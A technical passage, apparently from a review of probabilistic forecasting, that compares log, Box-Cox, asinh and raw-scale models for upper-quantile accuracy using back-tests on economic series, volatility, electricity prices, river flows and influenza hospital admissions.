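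The argument for scoring on the log scale is that a raw-scale average may depend on a handful of peaks, which makes it a poor guide to how a model will perform elsewhere. Health authorities may also care most about when cases start to rise from a low level, while absolute errors are still small. Someone who wants to know which model best captures how an epidemic spreads has good reason to weight each region and week about equally. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both scales, and mention weighted sums of the two for users who can state their priorities.

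Neither average alone is a good test of the 99% quantile, because 21 of the hub's 23 quantile levels are at or below 95%. A forecaster who needs that quantile should also report its pinball loss and the number of observations above it, a count that does not depend on the scale.

### The logarithmic score, and logs of scores

The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, avoids the choice of scale. The density of log Y at log y is y times the density of Y at y, so moving to logs subtracts log y from every forecaster's score and leaves the differences between forecasters unchanged. However, the score penalizes forecasters very severely for an occasional outcome that they considered almost impossible. It also requires a density, which a set of 23 quantiles does not provide, and like every proper score it is subject to Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem.

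It is a mistake to take the logarithm of the scores instead of computing the scores on log-transformed forecasts and outcomes. Bosse and colleagues simulated outcomes from a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and σ = 1, and computed the average logarithm of the CRPS for forecasts with different values of σ. The average was lowest at σ = 0.9. A forecaster minimising this average would therefore report a 99% quantile of 8.1 instead of 10.2, and 1.8% of outcomes would exceed it instead of 1%. Taking logs of the scores exaggerates the differences between very small scores, so it rewards a forecaster for occasionally being very close and penalises large misses too little.

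Dividing each score by the outcome to get a relative error can also make the score improper. Scaling both the forecasts and the outcome by the last value known at the time of the forecast keeps the score proper, because that value doesn't depend on the outcome.

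## Back-tests on economic series, volatility and electricity prices

Most back-tests that compare log-scale and raw-scale models score a point forecast for each period, usually of the mean or median. They show when a log-scale model describes a series well, but they test the upper quantiles only indirectly. Studies of electricity prices, and a few of volatility, test quantiles directly, though seldom above the 95% level.

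### Stock indices, output and consumption

Lütkepohl and Xu compared the two scales on 23 economic series: nine monthly stock indices from 1990 to 2007, and quarterly GDP and private consumption from 1980 to 2006 for seven countries each. They fitted autoregressions to the changes in each series and to the changes in its logarithm, and refitted both whenever a new observation arrived. They exponentiated the log forecasts and divided their mean squared error in original units by that of the raw-scale forecasts. A ratio below 1 means the log forecasts had the smaller error.

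Taking logs helped more often than not. For the stock indices, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.24, and most of those above 1 came from the forecast period that included the market fall of the early 2000s. The spread was much wider for GDP and consumption. The table shows some of the ratios for forecasts four quarters ahead, from models fitted to data from 1980 onwards.

| Series | Forecasts for 2000–2006 | Forecasts for 2003–2006 |
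|---|---|---|
| Belgian GDP | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| US GDP | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Danish GDP | 1.52 | 0.37 |
| Japanese GDP | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Norwegian consumption | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Japanese consumption | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| UK consumption | 5.22 | 7.82 |

A ratio of 0.09 means that the typical error was about 70% smaller with logs, and a ratio of 7.82 means that it was almost three times as large. The ratios depend heavily on the period. For Danish GDP, logs appear to make the forecasts worse over the full seven years but much better over the last four. The shorter period contains only about 13 forecasts at this horizon, and they overlap, so the extreme ratios are imprecise even where the difference is statistically significant.

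Lütkepohl and Xu conclude that taking logs improves forecasts when it stabilises the variance and can make them less accurate when it does not. They judged stability by eye, from plots of the changes in each series and in its logarithm. For Norwegian consumption, the log changes were clearly steadier. For UK consumption, the changes seemed to become more variable over time and the log changes less variable, so neither scale was stable. The plots cover the whole sample, including the years being forecast, so a forecaster in 2000 could not have seen them.

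The trend probably explains as much of the difference as the variance does. Suppose a series starts at 100 and grows by 2% a quarter. After 80 quarters it stands at 488, an average rise of 4.8 a quarter. A raw-scale model that projects this average adds 19 over the next four quarters, but continued growth of 2% a quarter adds 40. For most of the stock indices, the selected models had no lags, so each forecast was the latest value plus an average rise, in points on the raw scale and in per cent on the log scale. The mean squared errors for these indices therefore compare two trend lines and contain no information about the spread.

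The simulations in the same study fit this explanation. When the simulated series had an average growth rate of zero, logs reduced the error noticeably only if growth was very persistent. With an upward trend and persistent growth, logs cut the mean squared error four periods ahead to as little as a fortieth of its raw-scale value. Lütkepohl and Xu attribute this to the variance, which changes more when a series climbs faster, but a faster climb also makes the trend more curved. When they simulated series whose changes were stable on the raw scale, logs always did worse, with a mean squared error up to 6.5 times as large.

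The failure for UK consumption may have a similar cause. The series is in current prices, so a log-scale model fitted to data from 1980 onwards projects an average growth rate that includes the high inflation of the early 1980s. Starting the data in 1985 or 1990 lowers the ratio for 2003–2006 from 7.8 to 4.6, which is still a large loss.

A wrong trend also moves the upper quantiles. In the example of 2% growth, the raw-scale forecast is 507 and the true median is 528. If the standard deviation of the outcome is 2% of its level, the forecast 97.5% quantile is also about 528, and half of all outcomes exceed it. With a spread this small, the lognormal and normal distributions have almost the same shape, so the choice of scale affects the forecast almost entirely through the trend.

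### 530 monthly series

Proietti and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Does the Box-Cox transformation help in forecasting macroeconomic time series?*, used a much larger collection of monthly series, 379 of industrial production and 151 of retail turnover, from the United States, the United Kingdom and ten euro area countries. For each series they estimated the Box-Cox power λ that gives the smallest one-month-ahead prediction error, after adjusting the errors to comparable units. The method does not assume that the transformed series is normally distributed.

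Proietti and Lütkepohl rejected the raw scale (λ = 1) for 99 of the 530 series (19%). For 94 of those 99, the estimate was compatible with a log (λ = 0). One example is French clothing production, which fluctuated more when production was higher. Its estimated λ was 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.61. The interval narrowly excludes the log, but they think it may be too narrow and the log may be adequate.

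The raw scale may also be wrong for the other 431 series, where the test did not reject it. The λ estimates averaged 0.29 over all 530 series and −0.27 over the 99 rejections, which implies an average of about 0.42 for the rest, closer to the log scale (λ = 0) than to the raw scale (λ = 1). In the earlier comparison of forecasts with the same median and central spread, the 99% quantile was 216 at λ = 1, 250 at λ = 0.5 and 320 at λ = 0. A test that cannot distinguish between these values of λ leaves the upper quantile very uncertain.

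For the back-test, Proietti and Lütkepohl fitted autoregressions to year-on-year changes, using a moving window of six or ten years. They made seven forecasts from transformed data, one using the estimated λ and six using logs, cube roots and square roots, each with and without a correction for the mean. For each series, they tested whether the best of the seven had a significantly smaller mean squared error than the raw-scale forecast. The table gives the percentage of series with a significantly smaller error.

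| Target | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the series | 18.3 | 15.8 | 13.6 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Year-on-year growth | 20.0 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 7.4 |

At the 5% significance level, about 5% of series would pass a single test by chance. Picking the best of seven forecasts before testing raises that share, so the results at 12 and 24 months provide little or no evidence that transformations help.

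In Lütkepohl and Xu's comparison, by contrast, the gains grew with the horizon. The difference in design may explain this. A trend has less time to curve over a window of six or ten years than over the 20 years or more in most of the GDP and consumption samples, so the log and raw scales project similar trends from the shorter window. Long-horizon errors also overlap, which makes real differences harder to detect.

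The estimated λ was only a modest guide to which series would benefit. One month ahead, transformed forecasts were significantly better for 29% of the series where the estimate had rejected the raw scale and 16% of the others. The method's recommendation on whether to transform matched the back-test for 391 series, but never transforming would have matched it for 432. Proietti and Lütkepohl still consider the method a valuable tool for this decision.

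Correcting the forecasts for the mean helped more at long horizons. Among the series with significant gains one month ahead, the plain exponentiated forecast was best for 34 and the corrected log forecast for 10. At 12 months, the plain forecast was best for 5 and the corrected forecast for 17. The correction grows with the variance of the forecast error, so at short horizons it may be too small to make up for the error in estimating it.

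### Estimating the power for many series

*Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis* (Britto, 2026) gives another reason for caution about estimated powers. Britto forecast 245 quarterly US series from a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis database, one quarter ahead, over the 48 quarters to September 2025. All the forecasts came from the same kind of model, in which three common factors drive the series. One version used the database's standard choice of logs or raw values for each series, another used the usual Box-Cox estimate of λ, and a third used a λ chosen to make the changes in the series as stable as possible.

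| Transformation | Mean error | Median error | Series significantly better than a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard choice of log or raw | 1.14 | 0.58 | 70% |
| Usual Box-Cox estimate | 1.31 | 0.66 | 47% |
| λ that stabilises the changes | 1.16 | 0.61 | 67% |

The errors are mean absolute scaled errors, which are below 1 when a forecast beats a random walk. The usual Box-Cox method did worst on every measure. It estimates λ from the levels of the series, although in a trending series the changes matter more for the next forecast. When Britto simulated random walks in logs, the usual method often failed to give λ = 0, while the method based on changes gave values close to 0.

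Even the better method could not identify λ in random walks on the raw scale that started at 100 and moved by only a fraction of a per cent a year. Over such a narrow range, every power transformation is almost a straight line. Britto advises treating a flat likelihood as a weak signal, not as support for any particular λ. If the series later moves far from its past range, the choice of λ may start to matter, even though the past data could not identify it.

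### Why squared error does not settle the upper tail

All these economic back-tests scored point forecasts, mostly by squared error, which depends only on the forecast value and the outcome. In the earlier example, a lognormal and a normal forecast had the same mean of 113.3 but 99% quantiles of 320 and 254. If the mean is the point forecast in both cases, the squared errors are always identical, so they can't show which quantile was better, however much data there is.

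Squared error can favour the wrong distribution, because the mean minimises expected squared error, whereas exponentiating a log-scale forecast without a correction gives the median. With normal log errors and σ = 0.5, reporting the correct median instead of the mean raises the expected squared error by about 5%. A raw-scale model with the right mean but a poor upper tail would therefore score better than a log-scale model that has the correct distribution but reports its median.

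The choice of scale can matter for quantiles even when the two scales tie in squared error. Lütkepohl and Xu say that a raw-scale forecast is a plausible competitor because the model can capture the mean, while logs mainly affect the variance. But a 97.5% quantile depends on the variance as well as the mean. A raw-scale model with a constant spread can forecast the mean as accurately as a log-scale model and still set its upper quantile too low when the series is high and too high when it is low.

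There seems to be no published back-test on economic or demand series that reports the coverage of upper quantiles from log-scale and raw-scale fits of the same model. The 530 monthly series could be used for one. With 60 one-month-ahead forecasts per series, there would be 31,800 forecasts, and about 795 outcomes should exceed the 97.5% quantiles if those quantiles are correct. That would be enough to compare the two scales separately at high and low levels of the series, although recessions affect many series at once and would reduce the effective sample size.

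### Volatility

Volatility forecasters often fit their models to the log of variance, because variance is positive and extremely skewed. Appiah, Trindade and Rachev (2026), in *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, studied 16 exchange-traded funds and trusts and five US stocks on 1,715 trading days from January 2020 to October 2026. Each day they forecast the average variance over the next five sessions, which they measured from opening, high, low and closing prices.

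They fitted linear regressions and boosted trees to the log of this variance, then returned to the original scale either by plain exponentiation or by a sequential form of smearing. The smearing multiplies the exponentiated forecast by the average ratio of outcome to forecast over up to 504 past forecasts, using only outcomes already known on the day of the forecast.

The main score was QLIKE, a standard loss for variance forecasts. For an outcome Y and a forecast f, it is

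Y/f + log f.

Its expected value is smallest when f is the mean of Y, so a correction for the mean should lower it. In the table, a more negative score is better.

| Model and training data | Plain exponentiation | With smearing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, latest 1,008 days | −3.1759 | −3.1967 | −0.0208 |
| Boosted trees, latest 1,008 days | −3.0712 | −3.1089 | −0.0377 |
| Linear regression, all days since 2004 | −3.1962 | −3.2065 | −0.0103 |
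| Boosted trees, all days since 2004 | −3.1849 | −3.1937 | −0.0088 |

Smearing lowered the loss in all four cases. The change of 0.0088 is about as large as the increase in loss from setting every variance forecast 12% below the true mean, so the improvement could matter in practice. But the 95% interval for this change runs from −0.0187 to 0.0005, which just includes zero. The p-value is 0.03 before correcting for the study's ten comparisons and 0.09 after.

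Appiah and colleagues also fitted a linear model for the log of the mean by minimising QLIKE directly, so it needed no correction after exponentiation. With all the data since 2004, it scored −3.2070, compared with −3.2065 for the log-scale regression with smearing. For the mean, a log link and a corrected log transformation worked about equally well here.

The study also shows how a few extreme values can decide a comparison by squared error. With all the data, the log-scale regression had a better QLIKE score than the boosted trees, but its mean squared error was almost twice as large. One of the 21 instruments, an oil fund, accounted for 95% of the net difference in squared error, and the forecasts made on 21 April 2020 alone accounted for 66%. The difference was far from statistically significant.

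These are forecasts of the mean variance, so they do not show whether a log-scale model gives a good 97.5% quantile of variance.

Other studies forecast volatility quantiles directly. *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility* (2013) compares linear quantile regression with a long-memory time series model that uses a mixture of lognormal and normal distributions. The mixture model generally had poorer coverage but often a lower pinball loss. For volatility forecasts at medium horizons, quantile regression seemed to do better, especially in the upper tail. This roughly compares an assumed lognormal with a direct fit, but the methods differ in more than the scale, so the scale may not explain the difference in performance.

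A forecast that responds well to current conditions can have a low pinball loss despite poor coverage if its quantiles are slightly too low. In the earlier simulation, one forecaster knows the current mean and another always issues the same forecast. If the informed forecaster sets the 95% quantile 1.3 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.645, coverage is only 90%, but the expected pinball loss is 0.110, compared with 0.146 for the uninformed forecaster, whose coverage is exactly 95%. A risk manager could correct the informed forecaster's coverage by raising the quantiles, but no such adjustment can supply the information the other forecaster lacks.

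*Modelling and Forecasting the Realized Range Conditional Quantiles* (2014) also supports direct fitting. Its quantile regression had a lower pinball loss than a conventional volatility model at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels, and did particularly well on a density score that gives more weight to the upper tail. The paper attributes these results to coefficients that differ between quantile levels. A conventional model can get some of this flexibility by letting the variance change with the predictors, so the result does not show that the raw scale itself is better.

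### Electricity prices with and without asinh

Electricity prices can fall below zero when wind and solar output is high and demand is low, so forecasters often use asinh in place of the log. In *Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices*, Janczura (2024) reports results with and without asinh for the same German prices. The data are hourly day-ahead prices from 2017 to 2020. The forecasts cover 2019 and 2020, with separate models for each hour of the day.

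Janczura compared 12 methods, all starting from the same five autoregressive models. Ten add the distribution of past errors to one model's point forecast. The other two combine the five point forecasts, using a separate regression for each level of the distribution. Half of the 12 methods work with quantiles and half with expectiles. Expectiles minimise an asymmetric squared error instead of an asymmetric absolute error, so they depend on how far outcomes lie from the forecast. Janczura converted the expectiles to quantiles for the comparison.

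The table shows results averaged over the 24 hours and, for the methods based on past errors, also over the five models. The pinball loss is averaged over all the percentiles.

| Method | 5% coverage, raw → asinh | 95% coverage, raw → asinh | Pinball loss, raw → asinh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression averaging | 8.8% → 7.5% | 93.6% → 91.8% | 2.16 → 2.00 |
| Expectile regression averaging | 8.0% → 5.3% | 94.2% → 94.3% | 2.18 → 1.98 |
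| Quantiles of past errors | 7.1% → 6.5% | 94.1% → 92.7% | 2.29 → 2.06 |
| Expectiles of past errors | 7.1% → 5.1% | 94.0% → 94.4% | 2.29 → 2.06 |

The transformation improved the pinball loss and the 5% coverage of all 12 methods. At the 95% level, it slightly improved the six expectile methods and worsened the six quantile methods. With quantile regression averaging, 5% of prices should have exceeded the 95% forecast, but 8.2% did with the transformation and 6.4% did without it. With the transformation, the coverage of quantile regression averaging differed significantly from 95% in 22 of the 24 hours, compared with 3 for expectile regression averaging.

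Choosing by pinball loss alone would mean using asinh for every method, including those whose upper quantiles then had worse coverage. The results do not show whether the transformed 95% forecasts were worse overall, because they may have followed the price more closely while being too low on average.

The transformation may explain why the gain was strongest in the lower tail. Janczura subtracts the mean price and divides by the standard deviation before applying asinh, which compresses unusually low prices as well as high ones. Suppose the mean is 40 euros and the standard deviation 15, and a method adds and subtracts 0.5 on the transformed scale. Around a forecast of 40, the interval extends 7.8 euros each way. Around a forecast of 70, it extends 21 euros up and 14 down, and around a forecast of 10, 14 up and 21 down. The interval around the low forecast therefore allows for a collapse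 to negative prices on a windy day, which a log could not represent. It extends less far upward, where a sudden recovery in price would exceed the upper quantile.

Janczura converted the forecasts back to euros by simulating prices from the transformed distribution and inverting each one. Quantiles do not need this step, but expectiles do because, like means, they are not equivariant under nonlinear transformations.

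### Averaging over several transformations

A forecaster can also combine several transformations instead of choosing one. In *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, Uniejewski (2024) did this for hourly German and Spanish prices, with probabilistic forecasts for 2,377 days from June 2017 to December 2023. Fitting the same autoregressive model after each of five transformations gave five point forecasts for every hour. The transformations included asinh, a version of Box-Cox and a log mirrored around zero.

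Uniejewski combined the five forecasts in three ways: using them all as predictors in one quantile regression, using their average as the only predictor, and fitting a quantile regression to each and averaging the resulting probabilities. Each approach also had a smoothed version, which replaces the sharp corner of the pinball loss with a curve and usually gives wider intervals. The table lists the German result before the Spanish one, and the extreme percentiles are the five lowest and the five highest.

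| Method | Coverage of 90% interval | Pinball loss, all 99 percentiles | Pinball loss, 10 extreme percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five as predictors | 84.1% / 84.0% | 5.869 / 3.727 | 1.845 / 1.214 |
| Average of the five as predictor | 85.5% / 85.9% | 5.805 / 3.700 | 1.744 / 1.166 |
| Average of probabilities | 86.2% / 86.7% | 5.785 / 3.681 | 1.722 / 1.139 |
| Average of probabilities, smoothed | 88.1% / 88.6% | 5.782 / 3.679 | 1.705 / 1.124 |

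Averaging the probabilities worked best, with or without smoothing. From the first row to the last, the loss falls by less than 2% over all percentiles but by more than 7% over the extreme ones. When all five forecasts are used as predictors, the regression has to estimate a separate weight for each from only 182 days of data, and the forecasts are probably very similar. At the 99% level, fewer than two of those days should lie above the quantile.

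All the intervals were still too narrow, and the two-sided coverage does not show whether more prices fell above or below them. Uniejewski did not include a model fitted to untransformed prices, so the results show how to combine transformations but not whether to transform the prices at all.

The study also tested the quantiles in a simulated trading strategy for a battery owner. Each day the owner bids to buy power in the hour with the lowest forecast price and offers to sell it in the hour with the highest. The owner will pay no more than the upper end of the prediction interval and accept no less than the lower end. With the smoothed average of probabilities and a 94% interval, whose upper end is the 97% quantile, the profit per megawatt-hour in Spain was up to 3.5% higher than when the owner traded without price limits.

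## Back-tests on river flows and epidemic counts

River flows and epidemic counts can change tenfold within weeks, so the choice of scale should matter more for them than for GDP or retail sales. In the river tests it did, mainly by changing the width of the forecasts. For epidemics, the scale also determines how a forecast extends recent growth.

### Eight error models for daily flow

Hydrologists usually start with a model that predicts one flow per day from rainfall. To get quantiles, they add an error distribution around the prediction, with larger errors at higher flows. McInerney, Thyer and colleagues (2017), in *Improving probabilistic prediction of daily streamflow by identifying Pareto optimal approaches*, compared eight ways of doing this. Six assume that the errors are normal after a transformation, which makes the predicted flow the median of the forecast.

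The table shows how the typical error in each scheme depends on the predicted flow m, and how this affects the 99% quantile. In this example, every scheme has the same spread near a median of 100, equivalent to σ = 0.5 on the log scale.

| Scheme | Typical error | 99% quantile, m = 100 | 99% quantile, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard least squares | Constant | 216 | 1,116 |
| Weighted least squares | Rises in a straight line with m | 216 | 2,163 |
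| Log | Proportional to m | 320 | 3,200 |
| Log-sinh | Proportional to m, then levels off | 239 | 1,153 |
| Box-Cox, λ = 0.2 | Proportional to m^0.8 | 285 | 1,983 |
| Box-Cox, λ = 0.5 | Proportional to m^0.5 | 250 | 1,402 |
| Box-Cox, λ estimated | Proportional to m^(1−λ) | Depends on λ | Depends on λ |
| Reciprocal | Proportional to m² | Infinite | Infinite |

The row for weighted least squares is based on a line through zero. The reciprocal scheme has no finite 99% quantile here because a normal distribution for 1/flow gives some probability to values below zero.

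The log-sinh transformation is

(1/b) × log(sinh(a + b × flow)),

where a and b are positive constants. It is close to a log when a + b × flow is small and close to a straight line when it is large. In original units, the typical error is proportional to tanh(a + b × m), which levels off at high flows. The table uses a = 0 and b = 0.01, so the levelling off starts at flows of around 100. With b = 0.001, it starts at around 1,000, and the 99% quantile for m = 100 is 316, almost the same as with logs.

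McInerney and colleagues tested the schemes with two rainfall models on 23 rivers in Australia and the United States, 17 that always flow and 6 that run dry part of the time. *Recent learnings towards achieving high quality probabilistic predictions in practical applications*, by Kavetski, McInerney and colleagues, defines the three measures the same research group uses to judge such forecasts. Reliability means calibration, and precision means sharpness, measured by the average standard deviation of the forecast distribution. Volumetric bias is the difference between the mean forecast and the mean observed flow.

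No scheme came first on all three measures. The next table lists the winners, based on median results across the rivers, as given in Thyer, McInerney and colleagues' own presentation, *Improving probabilistic predictions of daily streamflow*.

| Type of river | Best reliability | Best precision | Smallest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flows | Log | Box-Cox, λ = 0.2 | Box-Cox, λ = 0.5 |
| Runs dry | Box-Cox, λ = 0.2 | Box-Cox, λ = 0.5 | Box-Cox, λ = 0.5 |

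According to another slide, the log had the best reliability on both types of river, so the log and λ = 0.2 were probably similarly reliable on the rivers that run dry. The log was much less precise there. On those six rivers, the recommended schemes had a median precision of 40% of observed flow and a median bias of 4%, compared with 105% and 25% for an average performer among the other schemes.

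### Why the best scheme depended on the river

Weighted least squares also lets errors grow with the flow, but its error distribution is symmetric. The log scheme did better on rivers that always flow because it also reproduces the skewness and heavy tails of the errors. In the example with m = 1,000, both schemes have a typical error of 500, but their 99% quantiles differ by about 1,000.

For rivers that run dry, flows near zero inflate the spread on the log scale, and exponentiation carries this extra spread into the upper tail. The standard deviation in original units increases even more than the quantiles do. For a lognormal forecast with a median of 100, the standard deviation is 60 when the log-scale standard deviation σ is 0.5, 216 when σ = 1 and about 5,400 when σ = 2. Zeros distort the spread much less under a power transform with exponent 0.2 or 0.5, because it keeps them at a finite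 distance from the other values.

Estimating λ from the data often made the forecasts worse. On rivers that always flow, McInerney and colleagues found that the estimated λ tended to overfit the low flows and gave "abysmal" precision at high flows. A river has many more ordinary days than floods, so the ordinary days can dominate the estimate. Fixing λ at 0.2 avoids this but fits the low flows slightly worse.

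Log-sinh failed for a related reason. Woldemeskel, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating post-processing approaches for monthly and seasonal streamflow forecasts*, explain that its fitted parameters tended to put the levelling off well above the range of simulated flows. It then worked like a log transformation with two extra parameters to estimate, and did not restrain the upper tail as it could have with other parameter values.

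These comparisons test the upper quantiles only indirectly. Reliability covers the whole distribution, and the standard deviation shows how wide a forecast is but not whether its 99% quantile is right. The results for rivers that run dry also come from only six rivers.

### Treating zeros as censored values

Modellers usually treat zeros like any other value when fitting the error model, then replace negative forecasts with zero. In *Probabilistic streamflow prediction and uncertainty estimation in ephemeral catchments*, Kavetski, McInerney and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with censoring on 74 Australian rivers that had at least some days without flow. Censoring records a zero only as a value at or below a threshold, without specifying how far below, so zeros no longer widen the whole distribution by being treated as extremely small observations.

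On the 29 rivers with zero flow on 5% to 50% of days, censoring reduced the median precision measure of the log forecasts, where lower is better, from 4.3 to 0.6. On one river with zeros on 16% of days, the measure fell from 19 to 0.9 with logs and from 0.66 to 0.53 with a Box-Cox power of 0.2. Reliability also improved, so the narrower forecasts were not simply overconfident. Kavetski and colleagues still preferred the power of 0.2 for these rivers, but most of the log's disadvantage came from how the fit treated zeros.

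Neither method worked on the 11 rivers that were dry more than half the time. The median of the forecast equals the predicted flow, which is never negative, so the model can give zero flow a probability of at most 50%. A separate model for the probability of zero flow would remove this limit. Kavetski and colleagues plotted a period for one river that was dry on 61% of days. In that period, 88% of the flows above 0.25 millimetres a day exceeded the upper limit of the 95% interval without censoring, and 63% did with censoring.

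### Monthly forecasts for 300 Australian rivers

Woldemeskel and colleagues tested the log, log-sinh and Box-Cox (power 0.2) transformations in a forecasting system from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The system feeds rainfall forecasts into a river model, producing 6,640 simulated flows for each forecast. They then corrected these simulations using past errors on the transformed scale. For the log and Box-Cox transformations, they added 1% of the average flow to avoid problems with zeros. The tests used data for 300 rivers from 1980 to 2008 and covered forecasts for one month and three months ahead.

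They called a set of forecasts reliable if a test of the whole distribution did not reject calibration at the 5% level. To measure sharpness, they divided the distance between the 1% and 99% quantiles by the same distance in a reference forecast based on historical flows. In the table, a river has high skill if its forecasts are reliable and sharper than this reference in at least 10 months of the year.

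| Result | Log | Log-sinh | Box-Cox, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers with reliable forecasts, 1 month | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Rivers with reliable forecasts, 3 months | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| Rivers with high skill, 1 month | 33% | 33% | 84% |
| Rivers with high skill, 3 months | 12% | 22% | 54% |

The CRPS was similar for all three transformations, but in half of the rivers the power of 0.2 narrowed the range between the extreme quantiles by at least 30% of the reference width. In the high-flow months of dry regions, it narrowed the range by 40% to 60% in more than half of the rivers. A forecaster who looked only at the CRPS would have had no reason to prefer any of the transformations, because the score gives so little weight to the extreme quantiles.

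The reliability test is also weak in the upper tail. Each river has 29 forecasts for a given calendar month, so the expected number of outcomes above the 99% quantile is only 0.3, and a quantile that was much too low could easily pass. Pooling all the one-month forecasts would give about 104,000 cases and about 1,000 expected exceedances, which would show much more clearly whether outcomes exceeded the narrower forecasts' 99% quantile too often. Woldemeskel and colleagues did not include this count in their measures. Their results show that the log forecasts were wider than the overall calibration test required, but a reservoir operator would still need to check the 99% quantile separately.

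### Flowracle and its downward correction

Flowracle, a forecasting system from Google Research, fits quantiles directly, without assuming an error distribution. Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider (2026), in *Probabilistic seasonal streamflow forecasting across California's snow-fed basins through agentic discovery*, describe how AI agents developed it under human guidance. It forecasts monthly flows in 23 Californian river basins one to six months ahead, at 13 quantile levels from 1% to 99%. Three boosted-tree models minimise pinball loss on

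log(1 + flow/10,000),

with flow in acre-feet, the unit of volume used in American water management (about 1,233 cubic metres). One of the three works with departures from each basin's usual log flow for the month. The system takes a weighted average of their log quantiles and then subtracts 0.65 × 0.0694 = 0.0451 from every quantile before exponentiating. The number 0.0694 is the variance of the system's prediction errors on the log scale, measured on training data held out from the fit. The agents' automated search chose the factor of 0.65.

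The subtraction lowers forecasts of large flows by about 4.4%. The 1 inside the logarithm makes the percentage cut larger for small flows. A forecast of 100,000 acre-feet falls by 4.9%, one of 10,000 by 8.8% and one of 1,000 by 49%. Any forecast below about 460 acre-feet becomes zero.

Lopez-Gomez and colleagues justify the correction on the grounds that exponentiating noisy estimates of log quantiles biases them upward. But the size of the correction is hard to explain this way. If the estimates have variance s², subtracting s²/2 removes the average bias. The figure of 0.0694 includes unpredictable variation in the flows as well as estimation noise. Even if it were all estimation noise, removing the bias would require subtracting only 0.0347, less than the 0.0451 that Flowracle subtracts.

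The shift that minimises expected pinball loss in original units also differs between quantile levels. Suppose log errors are normal, and 0.01 of the 0.0694 is estimation noise. For large flows, the best shift lowers the 10% quantile by 3.5% and the median by 1%, but raises the 90% quantile by 1.5%. Noise makes a high quantile too low too often, and at the 90% level this matters more than the upward bias. A uniform subtraction is right only if the forecasts are too high at every level for some other reason.

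The next table shows how the subtraction would affect already calibrated quantiles, for large flows and normal log errors with a variance of 0.0694.

| Stated level | Coverage after subtracting 0.0451 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 43.2% |
| 90% | 86.7% |
| 95% | 93.0% |
| 99% | 98.4% |

The share of outcomes above the 99% quantile would rise from 1% to 1.6%. The correction nevertheless improved the forecasts that Lopez-Gomez and colleagues scored. Pinball loss, averaged over the 10%, 50% and 90% levels, fell by 2.0% for single months and 3.1% for April to July totals, and median volume bias fell by 63.8%. The original quantiles were therefore probably too high. However, the average over three levels does not show whether the 90% quantile improved, and it does not measure the 99% quantile.

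Observed coverage gives a more direct check. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues compared the corrected forecasts of April to July totals in 2021–2025 with Bulletin 120, California's official water supply forecast. They used 225 forecasts for 15 basins, issued in February, March and April.

| Share of outcomes | Calibrated forecast | Flowracle | Bulletin 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 10% quantile | 10% | 16.4% | 22.2% |
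| Above the 90% quantile | 10% | 9.3% | 2.7% |

Flowracle's 90% quantile was close to its stated level, but its 10% quantile was still too high. If the seasonal totals had the same error variance as the monthly flows, then without the correction about 7% of outcomes would fall above the 90% quantile and 21% below the 10% quantile. Subtracting the correction therefore seems to have compensated for forecasts that were too high overall in these years.

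The way Flowracle adds up months may also have improved its upper quantile. It builds the seasonal total by adding simulated monthly flows of the same rank, which assumes perfect rank correlation between months. In the historical data, the rank correlation between adjacent months averages 0.87. Assuming perfect correlation usually makes the upper quantiles of the total too high, which would offset part of the downward correction.

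The comparison with Bulletin 120 does not isolate the effect of the log scale, because the two forecasts also use different models and predictors. Bulletin 120 relies mainly on a separate regression for each basin, while Flowracle uses trees trained on all the basins together. Flowracle includes soil moisture and tropical weather patterns, and Bulletin 120 has used snow measurements from aircraft. Bulletin 120's errors also suggest that its forecasts are too high at both ends, which could come from a warming climate or outdated relationships between snow and runoff. Isolating the effect of the scale would require training Flowracle's trees on untransformed flows with the same predictors.

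The 225 forecasts also cover only five runoff seasons. Neighbouring basins share winter storms, and three forecasts target each season's total. One of the years had less runoff than any in the training record, and another had California's largest April snowpack in over seventy years. The usual range for chance variation, 6.2% to 14.2% of outcomes in each tail, is too narrow because it assumes independent forecasts.

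### Influenza admissions with and without a fourth root

The Flusion influenza model gives a cleaner comparison because its developers changed only the transformation. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which had the best average score in the US government's 2023/24 influenza forecasting challenge. Each week it forecast hospital admissions in every state for the current week and the next three, at the 23 quantile levels common in COVID-19 forecasting.

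Before fitting, Flusion converts admissions to a rate per 100,000 people and takes the fourth root. This is equivalent to a Box-Cox transformation with λ = 0.25 and works for weeks with no admissions. When random variation in independent cases and proportional changes in transmission both matter, a fourth root is a reasonable compromise between the square root, which suits the first, and the log, which suits the second.

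Flusion's most important component is a set of boosted trees that minimise pinball loss at each quantile level and forecast the change in the transformed rate since the latest report. Suppose the upper quantile of that change is 0.5 before any rescaling. If the latest rate is 1, the upper quantile of the new rate is (1 + 0.5)⁴, or 5.1. If the latest rate is 16, whose fourth root is 2, the upper quantile is (2 + 0.5)⁴, or 39. The increase is larger in the second case, but the ratio of the upper quantile to the latest rate is smaller.

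Ray and colleagues refitted this component without the fourth root and kept the other steps. They also tried training it only on hospital admissions, without two older sources of influenza data, and training a separate model for each state.

| Version of the boosted trees | WIS | Absolute error of median | 50% interval coverage | 95% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth root, full data | 30.3 | 46.3 | 52.9% | 94.7% |
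| No transformation, full data | 31.1 | 48.0 | 49.7% | 94.8% |
| Fourth root, separate model per state | 37.8 | 57.9 | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| Fourth root, hospital admissions only | 41.5 | 63.7 | 36.1% | 83.8% |
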